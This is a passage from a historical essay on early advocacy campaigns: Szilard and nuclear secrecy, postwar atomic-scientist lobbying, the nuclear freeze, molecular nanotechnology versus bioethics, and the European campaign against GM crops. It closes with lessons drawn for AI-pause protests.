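Secrecy didn't work very well for the other findings either. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army in July 1940 that a reactor could produce a new explosive element, much as Turner had predicted. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell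 far behind for other reasons.

### The letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs and urging him to support American research. Popular histories often treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

Roosevelt responded only by setting up a small committee on uranium. By early 1941 the committee had not convinced the officials in charge of wartime science that a bomb was worth building (Wellerstein 2014, *A bomb without Einstein?*). The push came from Britain, where in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of a rare form of uranium. A British committee investigated and agreed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls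 memorandum*, the two men could not join that committee because they were refugees, so they advised it as consultants.

The chairman of the American committee received the British report in 1941 and didn't pass it on. A British emissary, Mark Oliphant, then came to the United States and convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime research. Bush took control of the work, and by late 1942 the United States was building a bomb. Wellerstein doubts that the outcome would have been very different without Einstein's letter, but he allows that the first committee may have kept some physicists working on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work.

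Szilard may have hastened the bomb more as a physicist than as a letter writer. He began asking manufacturers for their purest graphite in July 1939, and kept pressing them about boron contamination after one company's expert had dismissed his concern. He was on Fermi's team when it ran the first reactor, in Chicago, in December 1942. Joliot's decision to publish may also have hastened the bomb, because it first prompted the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government, and Thomson later chaired the committee that convinced Vannevar Bush.

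Szilard wanted an American bomb because he feared a German one. In February 1942, the German army decided that uranium research would not produce results in time to affect the war and handed it to a civilian ministry. The Americans didn't know this, and their project grew fastest after Germany had largely given up. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the bomb was ready, and the United States used it on Japan over Szilard's objections.

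### The atomic scientists' movement

By 1945 several scientists on the project were more worried about what would follow the war. According to the CERN Courier, Szilard, James Franck and others in Chicago tried to tell policymakers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret. In June a committee under Franck sent the War Department the Franck Report, which estimated that other countries could overcome America's head start in three or four years. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of senior scientists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

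Szilard then organised a petition against using the bomb unless Japan was first given a chance to surrender on published terms. According to the Nuclear Museum, scientists at Oak Ridge, another project site, signed it readily until the military stopped it from circulating, on the ground that it revealed the existence of a usable weapon. President Truman probably never saw it. The Franck Report had no effect on the decision to use the bomb either, although it was right about the arms race. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

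The scientists did much better after the war, when they could speak in public. In October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill. It would have set up a powerful atomic commission that military officers could help run, and made sharing atomic information without permission punishable by prison. Representative Andrew May allowed a single day of hearings. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable, but many younger scientists thought it would ruin their field and start an arms race.

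Scientists could organise quickly because the Manhattan Project had gathered them at a few large sites. The four main sites agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*). In November the scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary (National WWII Museum, *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). The League of Women Voters and a large union federation supported the scientists, and Representative May added another day of hearings.

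Truman dropped the bill before the end of November. In December Senator Brien McMahon, whom the scientists had won over, introduced one that put civilians in charge, and it became law in August 1946. This was Szilard's clearest success. The first bill had the support of the president, the army and several of the country's most famous scientists, yet it failed within two months. Some of the credit belongs to Truman's own advisers, who disliked how little control it gave the president. But without the scientists, Congress might well have passed the first bill before many people noticed.

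The scientists had influence because legislators badly needed someone to explain the bomb and Hiroshima had made physicists famous. They also had a specific bill to stop, and few campaigns have all three advantages at once.

Civilian control didn't achieve what most of the scientists had wanted it to. The final law gave the military a liaison committee and let the president order the transfer of bombs to the armed forces. It also barred the government from sharing most atomic information with other countries, even Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Under the new civilian commission, the American arsenal grew from about ten weapons in 1946 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

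### The Baruch Plan

The movement's larger aim was international control, which had powerful supporters. In September 1945 Bush warned Truman that the alternative was "a secret arms race on atomic energy". In March 1946 a government report that Oppenheimer had largely shaped proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. The report argued that inspectors alone would not be enough, because a country could switch a plant from making fuel to making explosives. An authority that owned the plants would know at once if a government seized one.

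Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, with no country able to veto it, and said the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Security Council never adopted it.

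Baruch's terms made it easier for the Soviets to refuse, but a softer plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to let foreigners own Soviet mines. A few scientists had turned their idea into American policy in less than a year, but they couldn't choose who negotiated it or influence the Soviet government, which had to agree.

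### The nuclear freeze

The freeze campaign began 35 years after Hiroshima, when both superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads and many peace groups were competing for attention. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, published a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Existing groups had been asking the United States to stop alone, but she thought most Americans would support a halt if it applied to both sides.

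She was right about public opinion. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that activists collected more than 2.3 million signatures and that polls in 1983 found average support of 72%. A rally in New York in June 1982 drew nearly a million people by his account and 750,000 by Macmillan's. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. According to NukeWatch, about 18 million people voted on it across the country, and some 60% were in favour.

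None of these votes bound the government. The House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by two votes in 1982 and passed a weaker resolution the next year, but the Republican Senate voted down a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election by a wide margin. The movement then faded, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

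Wittner argues that the freeze campaign nevertheless moved President Reagan towards arms control. Reagan had opposed every earlier nuclear arms agreement. In April 1982, a month after senators announced a freeze resolution, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In late 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles in 1987 and to cut their long-range weapons in 1991.

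White House files confirm that officials took the campaign seriously. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, quotes a memo in which Reagan's national security adviser wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. But the files also show that staff planned to defeat the movement and borrow its language, so Reagan's softer words are weak evidence that he had changed his mind. Maar thinks the campaign was effective but that its own success undermined it. Politicians won votes with the slogan and then weakened the resolutions, and in 1983 Reagan took over the movement's appeal by promising a shield against missiles.

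Some of Reagan's biographers argue that he had always hated nuclear weapons and needed no persuading. The timing gives them some support, since he proposed scrapping medium-range missiles in 1981, before the freeze movement was a national force, and signed the treaty after the movement had faded. But most observers in 1981 thought he expected the Soviet Union to refuse the offer, and the White House was then worried about large protests in Europe. The movement probably changed what Reagan said and made arms control more attractive to him politically, but there is much less evidence that it caused the treaties.

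Forsberg's campaign had far more people than Szilard's, but none of them could settle the matter as Pegram did when he asked Fermi to keep quiet, or as a few dozen physicists helped to do when they turned senators against a bill. Szilard and his colleagues reached people with that power early, while one official or committee could still make the decisions, but then lost control of the consequences almost every time. The freeze campaign had to persuade two governments that had spent decades building arsenals, and even a million marchers could put direct pressure on only one of them.

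The Soviet government changed course mainly because Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. He met Western campaigners often and later said that antiwar organisations had shaped his thinking. He also needed to relieve a struggling economy of the cost of the arms race, and it suited him to credit the campaigners. But if he meant it, the freeze may have had its greatest effect on him, though he was still in charge of Soviet agriculture when Forsberg began drafting her proposal.

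## Molecular nanotechnology and bioethics: two young fields with opposite results

In 2016, Open Philanthropy was trying to build up the small field of AI-risk research, and Luke Muehlhauser looked at how other young fields had grown. He chose his cases mostly for their resemblance to AI-risk research and for how much historians had written about them. They included neoliberalism, molecular nanotechnology and bioethics. Molecular nanotechnology, or building objects atom by atom, still had little money or scientific support after three decades of advocacy. The founders of bioethics did far better, taking over the teaching of medical ethics in the United States within about fifteen years.

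Muehlhauser studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but nanotechnology only briefly, and he warns that his impressions of nanotechnology are more likely to be wrong.

### Drexler and the Foresight Institute

K. Eric Drexler came to nanotechnology from the movement for space colonies, which he had joined as a student at MIT. In 1981 he published a scientific paper arguing that engineered proteins could lead to machines that build things to atomic specifications. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he called these machines assemblers and said they could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. He expected them to end pollution and greatly lengthen human life. He also warned that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". Drexler thought someone would inevitably build assemblers within a few decades, so he wanted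 society to prepare.

That year he and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to organise discussion of the technology and its effects, according to MIT Technology Review. The institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes a proposal in which inspectors would approve designs one at a time and the public would get machines able to make only approved products. People could then have cheap computers and running shoes without anyone needing to break the safety rules. A companion chapter, *Policy and Prospects*, describes a scenario in which Japan, Europe and the United States race to develop the technology, partly in secret military programmes.

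Drexler argued that the United States and its allies had to research molecular nanotechnology vigorously because others might abuse it, and he never asked for a halt. He later compared failing to develop it to unilateral disarmament.

Foresight's founders had seen a mass movement up close in the L5 Society, a club for supporters of space colonies. In *California Dreamin'*, the historian McCray quotes an entrepreneur who helped launch Foresight as saying they wanted something less "mass-movement oriented". Their first members were space enthusiasts they already knew, and others came from Silicon Valley's computer and software businesses. Early donors included the software entrepreneurs John Walker and Mitch Kapor. Programmers who had made two or three million dollars when their companies went public would give a few thousand.

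Foresight also reached working scientists. About 150 people came to its first conference, in October 1989, where researchers from IBM, Bell Labs and DuPont spoke (Foresight Institute's *1989*). By 1993 it was awarding prizes to university and company scientists for research towards atomically precise construction. But its strongest support came from people in computing, who liked the idea of controlling atoms as they controlled bits, rather than from chemists, who were best placed to judge or build the machines Drexler proposed. When Drexler published a detailed technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), American publishers named it the year's best book in computer science.

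### The argument with Richard Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, became Drexler's best-known critic. In 2001 he argued in Scientific American that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said these fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to release the atoms they carried.

Drexler answered with an open letter in April 2003, and that December a chemists' magazine printed it with three more letters (Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). He said his machines had no such fingers and would instead bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let them react through ordinary chemistry, as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells.

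Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can't be used to make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he said, they would depend on chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler said the machines would contain no enzymes. They would resemble a factory, with conveyors and positioning arms that prevented unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until the right moment. Smalley conceded that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but said it would usually produce the wrong reaction. He thought very few reactions would work reliably.

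Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle their dispute. The New Atlantis sided with Drexler, saying that no critic had sustained a scientific case against him since he set out his ideas rigorously in 1992. That is a low standard, since a design that no one has refuted can still be impossible to build. Smalley's early objections were a poor guide too, because they were aimed at a machine that Drexler said he had never proposed.

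Smalley also worried that talk of disaster threatened public support and funding for the national research programme he had spent a decade promoting. The computer scientist Bill Joy, who had spoken at Foresight's 1989 conference, published a widely read essay in 2000 on the dangers of nanotechnology and other new technologies. Michael Crichton followed with the novel *Prey* in 2002.

Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him to work in nanotechnology. He became one of the field's most effective lobbyists, but he lobbied for research other than the molecular nanotechnology Drexler promoted.

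### The call for a moratorium

By August 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, was leading a campaign for a moratorium on commercial production of nanomaterials, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Opposition to Nanotechnology* (2002). ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) repeated that demand the following January and said that molecular manufacturing must not proceed, "even in the laboratory", until society had understood and assessed it.

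The group made its own neglectedness argument. Its director, Pat Mooney, said the technology was developing in "an almost-total political and regulatory vacuum" (ETC Group). The report described only five organisations that were watching the technology, including ETC and Foresight, which it called "decidedly pro-nano". Despite the call to close laboratories, ETC cared mainly about materials already on sale, such as the tiny particles in cosmetics. Molecular manufacturing took up four of the report's 80 pages, according to *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003).

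The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which shared Drexler's concerns, objected that a worldwide ban would drive research underground and create a dangerous black market (Nanotechnology Now). The American government's annual spending on nanotechnology continued to rise, reaching a peak of $1.9 billion in 2010.

### How the American programme left Drexler out

President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, when he asked Congress for an 84% increase in spending on nanotechnology research (The White House, *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative*, 2000). Congress gave the initiative a basis in law in December 2003, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* explains. Muehlhauser writes that the programme largely excluded Drexler, but he wrongly says that President George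 W. Bush created it in 2003.

McCray says scientists and officials largely ignored Drexler's contributions when they put the programme together in the late 1990s. Smalley's published attack and ETC's campaign both came later, so neither can explain why he was ignored at first, though they may have helped to keep him out afterwards.

Drexler argued that molecular machine systems had to be "a central priority" of the initiative. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) instead ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, whereas Drexler wanted machines to position them. The National Research Council's 2006 report considered his proposal anyway and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do.

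Some of his worries did get into the law. Congress asked for advice on self-replicating machines and their release into the environment, and told officials to consider the possible use of nanotechnology to develop AI that exceeds human capacity. Foresight had been raising such questions for 17 years, but by then so had Joy and Crichton, and it is hard to say who influenced the legislators.

Drexler may also have helped to raise the money. The New Atlantis argued that politicians who voted for nanotechnology thought they were investing in his vision. If that is even partly true, he had enormous leverage, because Congress provided about $20.9 billion between 2001 and 2015. But very little of it went to what he wanted, and most of the resulting products were modest improvements to existing ones, such as clear sunscreen and stain-resistant clothing.

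### Publicity, contempt and exclusion

Muehlhauser suggests that Drexler and his allies held back their own field. They sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, which annoyed chemists who thought unproven ideas were getting more attention than real research. Some chemists also wrongly assumed that the attention had brought in much money. The advocates then spoke dismissively of mainstream science, and chemists responded by shutting them out, which deprived the field of the people and grants it most needed.

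He sees the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. According to one cryonicist, scientists who study the effects of cold on living tissue changed their societies' rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser notes that this account may be biased.

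The history of nanotechnology only partly fits his explanation. Drexler published his first scientific paper five years before his popular book, but *Nanosystems*, which contained the detailed calculations, came six years after it. His publicity also attracted scientists, including Smalley. Smalley's fear for his funding suggests another reason for the hostility. Someone who tells the public that a technology could destroy life on Earth threatens the funding of everyone whose work shares its name, even if he is polite about their research.

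Another of Muehlhauser's cases shows that a new field can succeed even when its founders are contemptuous of the established one. From the 1940s, scholars at the University of Chicago began applying economics to law. One of them later recalled that Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then write articles explaining that everything everyone said about it was completely wrong, and that the replies would insist it was only 80% wrong. By the 1980s, law and economics was entering mainstream legal scholarship. Its founders were as rude as the nanotechnologists, but they published arguments that other law professors could check and use immediately.

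No assembler existed for chemists to use. The simplest explanation for molecular nanotechnology's slow growth is that the technology was not feasible as Drexler described it, or at least not for a very long time. Muehlhauser accepts that this might be the whole explanation, and he is very uncertain whether the advocates' behaviour made much difference. Cryonics doesn't help settle this, because its central claim is just as doubtful. A better test would be a field with equally speculative claims whose founders did the technical work first and got on well with researchers in neighbouring fields, but he doesn't offer one.

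### How outsiders took over medical ethics

American doctors had long treated medical ethics as a matter for their own profession, but their main professional body, the American Medical Association, did little with it. From 1903 until the 1970s, the association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles, which it cut to ten short statements in 1957.

This became harder to sustain during the 1960s. Surgeons began transplanting hearts, which raised questions about who should get one and when a donor counted as dead. In 1966 the doctor Henry Beecher exposed abuses in medical experiments, and in 1972 the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Theologians and philosophers began working on these problems full time.

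Philanthropists paid for much of this. The Hastings Center, founded near New York in 1969, had Rockefeller money from the start. Its founders hoped for a staff of four or five, but by the end of the 1970s the center had 15 and a budget of nearly $1 million a year. The Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University in 1971, and within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

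Officials soon needed these scholars' expertise. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a national commission to study the ethics of new medicine. Christiaan Barnard, who had performed the first human heart transplant, called the idea an insult to doctors. His teacher Owen Wangensteen could not see how theologians or philosophers would help, since "the fellow who holds the apple can peel it best". Mondale kept reintroducing his proposal, and in 1974 Congress created a commission on research with human subjects. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, was the main author of its Belmont Report, which set out principles for such research.

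Courts added to the demand. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that the father of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a permanent coma, could have her ventilator removed, and it suggested that hospitals consult ethics committees in such cases. A 1983 survey found committees in only 4.3% of larger hospitals. After a presidential commission published a model law for establishing them, the reported share reached 60% in 1985. Some of that rise may reflect differences between the surveys, but virtually every American hospital now has a committee or an equivalent.

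Medical schools changed nearly as fast. In 1972, none of the 94 schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% required one. Because the courses were new, there were hardly any textbooks, and teachers turned to the one Beauchamp had written with James Childress in 1979. A generation of doctors learned to reason from its four principles: respect for a patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

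It is less clear how much of this the philanthropists caused. Muehlhauser's impression is that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without them. The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey think it would probably have been stillborn, but they mean without federal grants as well as private ones. Judges and legislators would still have wanted advice, and they might have got it from lawyers or doctors who took up the subject. The money probably affected who gave the advice, and on what principles, more than whether anyone gave it. That is still a large effect for about $1–2 million a year, though Muehlhauser adds that the funders got lucky.

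### Was the change good?

Required courses and committees are evidence that bioethicists gained influence, but they don't show whether patients benefited. Most doctors who spoke publicly regretted their loss of authority. Wangensteen feared that well-meaning outsiders would hold back medical progress, and early bioethicists did tend to be more cautious than doctors about new treatments. If their caution delayed a treatment that worked, an uncounted number of patients died who might have lived.

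In *Thieves of Virtue*, Tom Koch objects that bioethicists had no medical training and judged from a distance, using principles too simple for the cases. He thinks this often hurt the most fragile patients.

Supporters can reply that the old arrangement had failed by its own standards. For two decades after the Second World War, many researchers experimented on people without proper consent, and their profession did not stop them. Rules requiring consent were a clear improvement. The value of bioethicists' other work, such as advising on bedside care, is harder to judge. Muehlhauser takes no side and says only that the effect was large.

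### Demand and defended ground

Both fields faced hostile experts, so hostility alone can't explain why one grew and the other didn't. Barnard was at least as scornful of philosophers as Smalley was of Drexler. But surgeons didn't control what bioethicists needed. Congress could appoint a philosopher to a commission over a surgeon's objections, whereas officials planning a research programme in chemistry naturally turned to chemists.

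Officials also had to make decisions about medicine that could not wait, as when judges had to rule on the care of patients on ventilators. No one in 1986 had to make such a decision about molecular assemblers, and when Congress later wanted experts on nanotechnology, Smalley and his colleagues had their own programme ready.

The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, offers the best evidence that it matters whether existing experts defend their authority. Europe had the same new medical technologies as America, but its medical societies had never given up their authority over ethics. The Dutch medical association negotiated rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities. In Britain, the health service quietly kept older patients off dialysis without consulting any bioethicists. Would-be bioethicists in both countries remained second-tier authorities. Europe also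 differed from America in other ways, including its courts and foundations, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that $10 million spent on bioethics in the Netherlands would have achieved much less than in America.

By the usual measure, both fields were extremely neglected when their founders began. Medical ethics was neglected largely because the medical profession regarded it as a distraction, and molecular manufacturing at least partly because many expert chemists didn't believe in it. A donor could have learned these reasons by talking to a few doctors and chemists, though the chemists might have been wrong, as the physicists who dismissed Szilard in 1935 were.

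The bioethicists also didn't start very early. When the Hastings Center opened, surgeons were already transplanting hearts, and Mondale had held his hearings a year before. The philanthropists were perhaps five years ahead of the first federal commission, while Drexler was asking people to prepare for a technology that was decades away.

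## The European campaign against genetically modified crops

The first European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops began about ten years before the crops reached Europe. Scientists make GM crops by altering a plant's DNA in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species, so that the plant can survive a weedkiller or poison the insects that eat it. During the 1980s the German Green Party, Britain's Green Alliance and a few other groups questioned whether genetic modification was safe and pressed officials for rules, while most of the public had never heard of the technology. By 1999 the European Union had stopped approving new GM products. In 2018 farmers in Europe grew GM crops on roughly 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

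In 1990, when few people cared about the subject, European governments adopted their first common rules on releasing GM organisms. Companies needed approval for each product, and a country could suspend an approved product on its own territory if it had grounds to think the product was dangerous. The campaign later depended on both provisions. *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006) notes that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had begun planning such rules in 1986, so it is unclear how much credit the early groups deserve for them.

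### Mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep

In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government acknowledged that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. GM crops began arriving in Europe the same year. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) describes how the press first celebrated a world first, then used phrases like "Hitler's dream" within a day and turned to eugenics and designer babies within three days.

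Neither event showed that GM food was dangerous. BSE spread through cattle feed made from animal remains, and Dolly was a clone produced for medical research. But people who had believed officials about beef now had a reason to doubt them about soya, so the reaction was less irrational than it looks. The groups that had campaigned on genetic engineering since the 1980s already had members and arguments when the wider public became interested.

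Charlie Harrison, who studied the campaign in 2023 for lessons about AI protests, reports that between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, 51% to 81% in Greece and 33% to 51% in Britain. Gaskell gives the same 1999 figures for France and Greece but 53% for Britain. Across the EU, opposition rose from 39% to 53%.

These percentages make the change look larger than it was, because they cover only people with a settled view. The survey asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging, and the researchers counted only those whose answers fitted one of three common patterns. Among all respondents, opponents rose from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. Many Europeans apparently stopped supporting GM food without becoming firm opponents of it.

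### National bans and supermarket withdrawals

Between 1997 and 2000, seven countries issued 13 bans on products that the EU had already approved (Seifert 2006, *Divided We Stand*). Italy issued four and Austria three. The law required new scientific evidence of danger, and the Commission's scientific committees never found the countries' evidence convincing. By 2006 only Britain had withdrawn its ban. When the Commission tried to act against the others in 2005, national environment ministers stopped it.

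Campaigners also targeted supermarkets that sold GM food, and Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets and ran media campaigns against them. The small British chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and major European supermarkets and manufacturers had followed by the spring of 1999. Gaskell thinks most of them wanted to protect their competitive position and were not especially worried about safety. The concession was easy to make because GM ingredients made food only slightly cheaper and gave shoppers no other obvious benefit. But members of the public in Gaskell's discussion groups took the withdrawals as confirmation that they had been eating something unsafe for years.

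Some activists destroyed trial fields, often in secret, to make experiments more expensive. Extra security for one later British wheat trial cost £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Part of that fall was probably due to the halt in approvals, which gave companies less reason to test crops they could not sell.

### How five governments halted approvals

A company that wanted to sell a GM product applied to one EU country, which assessed the risks. If another country objected and the countries could not agree, the Commission drafted a decision and national representatives voted on it. Approval needed a qualified majority, with larger countries having more votes. If the representatives and then the ministers reached no qualified majority for or against the draft, the Commission could decide alone. The procedure had no time limit, so a country could also stall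 by repeatedly asking the company for more information.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend all new approvals of GM products until the EU had rules for labelling them and tracing them through the food chain. They had 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to prevent a qualified majority.

The Commission could still approve products after a deadlock, but for years it did not use this power. It had mishandled the BSE crisis, and the European Parliament had threatened a vote of no confidence that could have forced it to resign, so it had good reason not to impose unpopular food on unwilling governments. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) later ruled on the halt, it attributed the blocked approvals to the five governments, the Commission or both, according to a case summary by InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental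 law.

Sources date this de facto moratorium differently, partly because no law ever created it. The last approvals, for two varieties of carnation, came in October 1998, according to a chronology by USTR, the American government's trade office. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* records that the WTO panel dated the moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, but the panel chose that end date because its own work began then. The moratorium ended on 19 May 2004, when the Commission approved a type of sweet corn (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*), so Harrison's end date of 2002 is too early. The EU went about five and a half years without an approval, but consistently told the WTO panel that there was no moratorium.

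The labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had asked for took full effect in April 2004, a month before approvals resumed. Campaigners gained more than these rules, as every approval from July 2004 until early 2006 covered importing and eating GM products, not growing them. The Commission had to issue all of these approvals alone because governments still could not agree. Despite the labelling rules, shoppers could hardly find a product with a GM label, because supermarkets had told their suppliers to avoid GM ingredients.

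### How much did the campaigners cause?

Harrison found no protests against GM food in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Activists got attention with small stunts, such as dressing as superheroes and taking over the headquarters of Monsanto, a large GM seed company. If these groups caused the moratorium, they had far more leverage than the much larger nuclear freeze campaign.

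Other factors helped the campaigners a great deal. BSE would have damaged trust in food regulators even without the campaign. Seifert thinks the European Parliament was probably the most important single cause of the Commission's general change in food policy. GM food was also unusually easy to give up. The Europeans who rejected it supported GM bacteria that make medicines, because they could see the benefit.

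Some of the best evidence that campaigning made a difference comes from Greece. In 1996 Greeks were among the Europeans more favourable to biotechnology in general, though about half of those with a settled view already opposed GM food. By 1999 they were the most hostile to GM food in the EU, and Gaskell suggests that an intensive national campaign that included supermarket boycotts may be the reason. All of Europe had heard about BSE and Dolly, so those events can't easily explain why opinion moved so much further in Greece than elsewhere.

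Public opinion doesn't fully explain which governments blocked approvals. In 1999 opposition in Italy was 51%, slightly below the EU average, yet Italy was one of the five blocking governments. Austria, where opposition was 70%, joined them only in 2000. The campaign's allies in government probably explain part of the difference. Greens ran the environment ministries in France and Italy, and in 2000 the French minister, Dominique Voynet, insisted that approvals could not resume until companies also accepted liability for damage. But Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg joined the blockade without Greens in government, so a campaign could win over other parties too.

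The EU's structure made each of these allies more valuable. Campaigners who persuaded one government got a national ban, and those who persuaded a few could hold up decisions for the whole EU. Companies faced different rules in different countries, which gave them a reason to accept strict common ones. The Commission often sets common standards close to those of the most cautious member states, because those countries' rules would otherwise obstruct trade within the EU. American campaigners had no comparable way to get a national halt by persuading a single state.

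The early groups were therefore close to a best case for preparing before a window of opportunity opens. They were organised before the trigger events, the necessary legal powers existed, and some of their allies held office. But they could not have known in 1985 that a cattle disease would make their subject urgent. A group that prepared equally well in a country with a single national regulator might also have achieved much less.

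### Harrison's lessons for AI protests

Harrison wanted to know whether protests could lead the United States to pause AI development on its own within about five years. He spent 70 to 80 hours reading about GM crops and surveyed six historians, then spent about ten more hours researching social movements. He disclosed that he had joined several AI protests, and he was less confident in his conclusions about AI than in his historical ones. He had also looked more briefly at other technologies, but his study is based mainly on one campaign that succeeded.

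He was optimistic for several reasons. Polls showed that the public worried about AI and broadly supported a pause, small AI protests had already received wide coverage, and he thought AI companies were lobbying no harder than biotechnology companies had. He was less hopeful about copying the supermarket campaign, because AI has too many uses to boycott and the companies did not rely on early profits. He advised protesters to stop quoting probabilities of extinction and to talk instead about the injustice of a few executives deciding for everyone, much as GM protesters had portrayed Monsanto as a villain.

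Harrison judged that the lack of political allies outweighed all the reasons for optimism. GM protesters had sympathisers in government, but in 2023 he could not tell whether any policymaker supported an AI pause.

Some of this was out of date by late 2026. Harrison used as his benchmark for lobbying the $140 million or more that biotechnology companies spent in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Election spending on AI approached that sum in 2026 alone, though more than half came from the side that wanted stricter rules. AI campaigners can no longer assume that their industry opponents are weaker than the ones GM protesters beat, but they have richer allies than Harrison expected.

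They also have political allies, including the sponsors of the bills to ban superintelligence in Congress and Parliament. Voynet could hold up approvals as a minister, but these allies can only ask their governments to act. Harrison's main obstacle has therefore shrunk, but it hasn't gone away.

Public concern has probably grown most. Harrison cited a survey in which fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. In the 2026 exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their vote. The questions are too different for a direct comparison, and many of these voters may care more about electricity bills than extinction. Activists and the public also had different concerns in the GM campaign. Activists talked a lot about damage to the environment, but the public was neutral about growing GM crops and objected mainly to eating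 them without being told. The campaign won anyway, perhaps because one policy could satisfy both complaints. PauseAI can't count on that, because many angry voters might settle for fewer data centres.

### A victory against scientific opinion

Major academies and expert bodies agree that food from GM crops is as safe as any other, according to *The state of the 'GMO' debate*. The campaign is therefore an awkward precedent for anyone raising money to oppose a technology. If a few small groups could keep a product that most experts consider safe out of Europe's fields, then early advocates can have enormous leverage even when they are wrong, and changing policy is no evidence that a group has done good.

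Campaigners opposed GM crops for reasons that a safety test does not address. They feared that a few corporations would control the seed supply, that farmers would use more pesticides and that smallholders would suffer. They also wanted labels, so that people could refuse GM food for any reason. Many supporters of GM food shared some of the unease, and 57% of supporters agreed that it was fundamentally unnatural.

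Caution about safety was also easier to defend in 1996 than it is now. Companies had been selling GM food for only about two years, and many of the governments that vouched for it were promoting the industry, so a reasonable person could have wanted to wait for better evidence. But governments that had imposed bans kept them as reassuring evidence accumulated, which suggests that a precaution can stay in place after the doubts that justified it have faded.

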